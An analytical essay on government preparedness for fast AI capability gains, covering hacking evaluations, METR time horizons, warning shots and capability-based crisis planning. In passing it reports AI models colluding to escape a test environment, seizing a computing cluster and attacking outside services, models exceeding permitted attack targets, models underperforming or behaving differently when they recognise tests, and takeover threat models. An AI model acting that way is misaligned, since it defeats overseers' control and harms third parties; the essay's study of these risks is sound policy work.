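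Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours is about five doublings, which would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. Mythos Preview reached 8 hours in roughly half a year, solving all six of AISI's tasks that take experts at least that long, on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because six tasks is a small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released. But an agency that had planned around either rate would have been more than a year late.

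### A jump that a general index can miss

Someone tracking overall AI progress would have seen little of this. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. According to an IFP report on automated AI research, Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

An index can stay on trend while one skill jumps. Suppose it averages 20 skills that each rise by 10 points a year. If hacking rises by 40 points instead, the index rises by 11.5, which looks like a slightly good year. (Epoch's method is more elaborate than an average, but any single number has this weakness.)

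A modest general improvement can also cause a large jump in one dangerous skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, not from training aimed at hacking. One of AISI's exercises is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If every step had to work, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would complete the attack in about 52%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

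The actual results were similar to the second figure. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defenders. An earlier version had done worse in AISI's tests, so a rule that requires only one test per named model could have missed the improvement.

Outsiders also mainly see the models that companies release. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an investigation in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace, but including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that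 much harder to believe. Anthropic redacted part of the analysis, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

### Did detection fail, or response?

According to IFP, the US government had more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level of hacking skill and was still largely unprepared. In the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies had access to the model.

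Testers predicted the direction of AI progress but misjudged its speed, so detection failed only in part. AISI concedes that its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. But the government didn't need a date to prepare the measures it ended up improvising. A year earlier, and at almost no cost, it could have chosen the task force's members, agreed which agencies would get early access and rehearsed the call to the banks. Even a perfect forecast would have helped only if it had led somebody to take these steps.

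IFP's budget for the American testing centre allots the most money to developing tests and standards, which only partly fits this diagnosis. IFP's later report fits better, because there IFP argues that the centre's autonomy and a direct line to a senior official matter more than its size.

Whether there was enough time also depends on what people needed to do with it. Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous to release, which gave some defenders a head start. Mozilla used Mythos to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and fixed a record 423 security issues in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. But OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which had similar skills. IFP estimated that Chinese and openly downloadable models were about 8 months behind the best American ones, and that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model like Mythos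 widely by the end of 2026.

Eight months is long enough to repair a browser but not to pass a federal budget. The administration wrote its 2027 budget request before the release, and Congress still hadn't finished the budget in early December.

Once an attack starts, defenders have far less time. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that attackers using AI may need as little as 25 minutes to go from breaking in to stealing data. A company that takes an hour to find someone authorized to disconnect a server would be too late to stop such an attack, even if its alarm worked.

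### When a model outgrows the test

METR has a measure like AISI's for software tasks, called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's results. The curve shows the model's chance of success, which falls from near certainty on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

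METR can locate that crossing only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). When METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, about two months later, the collection already had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

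Five tasks are too few to tell a good model from a much better one. If results on each task are independent, a model that can solve half of such tasks has a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five, which would make it look like a model that solves at least 80%. The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in them could lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

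When AISI measures time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, models succeed so often on the shorter tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker with a large budget could do. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would probably still improve with more.

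Longer tests are slow to build. To time three experts on each of ten 200-hour tasks, testers would have to pay for 6,000 hours of work, or about three years of one person's time. Even if all the experts started on the same day, the results would take five working weeks. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests giving up the time horizon in its original form at some point. In the commenter's view, METR may be able to tell next year whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon is over 200 hours.

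METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to figures from The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months.

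The new collection also tests judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about AI taking over AI research, but it also means that testers can't yet ask models to write harder tests.

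Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. At 80% success, the task length in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart had predicted. Naam blames tests that favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong over messier ordinary work. This is a good objection to using the chart to predict when AI will run a company, but it has less force for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

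A model that recognises a test might also perform below its real ability or behave better than it otherwise would. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but they can't be sure that this removes the problem, so a reassuring result deserves less weight than an alarming one.

### Would a warning shot settle the matter?

Because tests leave so much room for argument, some people expect governments to act only after a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear warning shot may never come.

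Its main argument is that harm doesn't grow in proportion to capability. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond that of humans) doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. The early signs are mild, such as a model that tries to escape in a small share of runs of a contrived laboratory test. By the time a model tries harder, people are used to hearing about escape attempts. A superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first and give people a chance to stop it.

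A clear disaster would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad users and that the world quickly needed better AI to defend itself.

The supplement also gives reasons to doubt that people respond well to shocks. Researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the COVID-19 pandemic. The supplement argues that even the possibility should have led to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock can therefore lead to drastic action, but the action may be one that somebody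 had already planned.

Some people expect safety effort to work like a thermostat, increasing after visible incidents. This has sometimes happened. Governments built a tsunami warning system for the Indian Ocean after the 2004 tsunami, and Texas paid for sirens after the 2025 flood. However, an AI incident may not reveal what was missing as clearly as those disasters did.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence for both sides. Several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. IFP adds that Anthropic and AISI have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

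Companies did respond to the breach. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own model with its own test, so the result is weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown. The breach probably contributed to both, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

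The legal response was much weaker. IFP points out that neither California's law on advanced AI nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. A federal bill introduced in July would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally, but companies won't have to comply unless it becomes law.

So far, visible incidents seem to prompt action, but the quickest action is voluntary and aims to prevent a repeat of the last incident. Advocates who want more than that should have a law drafted before the next incident.

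The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so a government review in the 30 days before release could have come too late. Monitoring can warn of this kind of harm only if it covers what a company does with its models internally.

### Tying action to thresholds

An if-then commitment lets an AI developer plan for a dangerous capability without predicting when it will arrive. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security before going further if its model can give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon. Capability evaluations test whether the model can do this, and a positive result triggers the promised action.

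*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in these promises. Developers set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. A company under commercial pressure may not keep a costly promise if its competitors don't make the same one, and Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals do. A developer's promise also covers only the developer. If a dangerous model escapes or is stolen, a government has to act, and the promise doesn't determine which agency would respond or what powers it would have.

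Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also warn against automatic tripwires in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of AI forecasts. (Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what it means when a model crosses a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

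The same review nevertheless recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If the 3.6-month doubling time is right and continues, models would reach tasks of two to three weeks between March and May 2027. METR's tests might then show that AI had crossed the threshold, while records of real work inside companies showed that it hadn't.

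That dispute is predictable, so a government can settle much of it in advance by choosing the test, the pass mark and who decides. As with flood forecasts, the trigger can automatically start only a review and cheap precautions, such as more frequent tests and tighter access, while expensive measures require a separate decision with a deadline.

### Planning without a forecast

Britain's pandemic plans show why a government might want preparations that work against more than one threat. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response ineffective. The ability to test large numbers of people quickly helps against most infections, unlike a stockpile of influenza drugs.

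Capability-based planning is a way to find the second kind of preparation. "Capability" here means something a government can do, not something an AI can do. Planners list government functions and check how many different scenarios each would help in, rather than ranking threats by likelihood.

The proposed method for AI has four steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios. The pilot covered loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This guards against a lopsided list. Of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism.
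2. List the functions. Each combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models". The researchers listed 65.
3. Rate every function in every scenario. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions: is it needed, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They then use three-point scales for how well it works and how much harm it does to others.
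4. Apply a decision rule to the completed matrix. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a function helps at least partly without severe side effects. A "decisive" rule counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis. Another rule counts only functions that have no substitute, and a stricter version of it looks only at scenarios that threaten human existence.

An invented matrix with two functions shows why the rule matters. Each entry measures how much a function helps, and neither function has severe side effects.

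| Function | Cyberattack | Engineered virus | AI out of control | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right agencies together | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cut off a deployed model | Hardly | Hardly | Decisively | Not needed |

Bringing agencies together scores four out of four under the no-regret rule and zero under the decisive rule. Cutting off a model scores one out of four under both.

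The pilot found a similar pattern. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start on them before it had settled its attitude to risk. Under the decisive rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models rose to 32%, the highest of any function. A government that followed only the no-regret rule might therefore be well prepared to coordinate a response but unable to shut down a deployed model.

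Scenarios in which people lose control of AI were the most demanding, and some of them required 12 of the 13 functions that the researchers rated. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response would work only about 28% of the time. Cyberattacks were the easiest class to handle with functions that a government could improvise, but the US government's improvised response to Mythos was not very encouraging.

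All these results are tentative. The researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 functions, with at most two ratings for each. Ratings of anything no government has tried are informed guesses. The method is presented as unweighted, but the choice of scenarios affects the weighting, since adding three more cyberattack scenarios would raise the score of every function that helps against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that the method produces a ranking, not a budget, and can't show when to pay for functions needed only after a trigger.

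The paper's most useful advice, which doesn't depend on its scores, is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators already exist. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built such networks after the crisis had begun.

### What can wait for a trigger

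Capability-based planning helps a government decide what to have, and triggers help it decide when to use it. As with armies, the government has to pay in advance for anything that takes longer to build than the warning is likely to last, even if it will be used only in a crisis.

Sarma and colleagues would fund technical expertise, testing, trend tracking and international forums whatever anyone believes about dates. They would base security measures on what a model can demonstrably do, without waiting for its release. Help for workers could respond to actual job losses. IFP's report on automated AI research adds several preparations for AI that might start to improve itself much faster. Their advice leads to roughly this division:

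| What to fund | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, access to unreleased models, trend tracking | Continuously | Otherwise nobody notices when AI crosses a threshold |
| Lead agencies, contacts and drills | Continuously | They cost little and help in most scenarios |
| Ways to verify how others use AI chips | Start now, expand later | The technology is immature |
| Vaccine factories running at low output | Continuously, expand in an outbreak | A new factory would take too long |
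| Powers and equipment to contain a model | Prepare now, use after a trigger | Officials may have only hours |
| Moving people and computing power out of automated AI research | After a trigger | It could delay useful progress for nothing |
| Large retraining programmes | After job losses appear | The losses show who needs help |

The verification row is an example of work that looks as if it could wait. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP doesn't think the evidence yet justifies slowing anything down. But if it ever does, companies and countries will want to check that their rivals are slowing down too, ideally without seeing each other's secrets. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this kind of verification. IFP estimates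 that an ideal cluster of AI chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with what could be lost by reaching an agreement that nobody can check.

If automated research produced jumps like Mythos every week, as IFP's most worrying scenarios assume, there would be no time to build anything after a trigger. IFP therefore wants the government and companies to write guidelines now for moving resources into safety research, defence and useful applications. They wouldn't have to follow the guidelines exactly, since the main benefit would come from having worked through the decision together.

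Some people go further and argue that governments should prepare fully for the earliest plausible date, because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues object that this argument could justify almost any spending. Early rules can also burden small companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. These objections are strong against expensive restrictions imposed before a trigger is reached, but much weaker against a team of testers or an agreed list of whom to call.

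Even the programmes that can wait need some early work. Sarma and colleagues note that governments can take years to pass the laws and set up the offices for better unemployment insurance and retraining. A government could postpone most of the payments until people had lost their jobs to AI, but it would need a working payment system by then.
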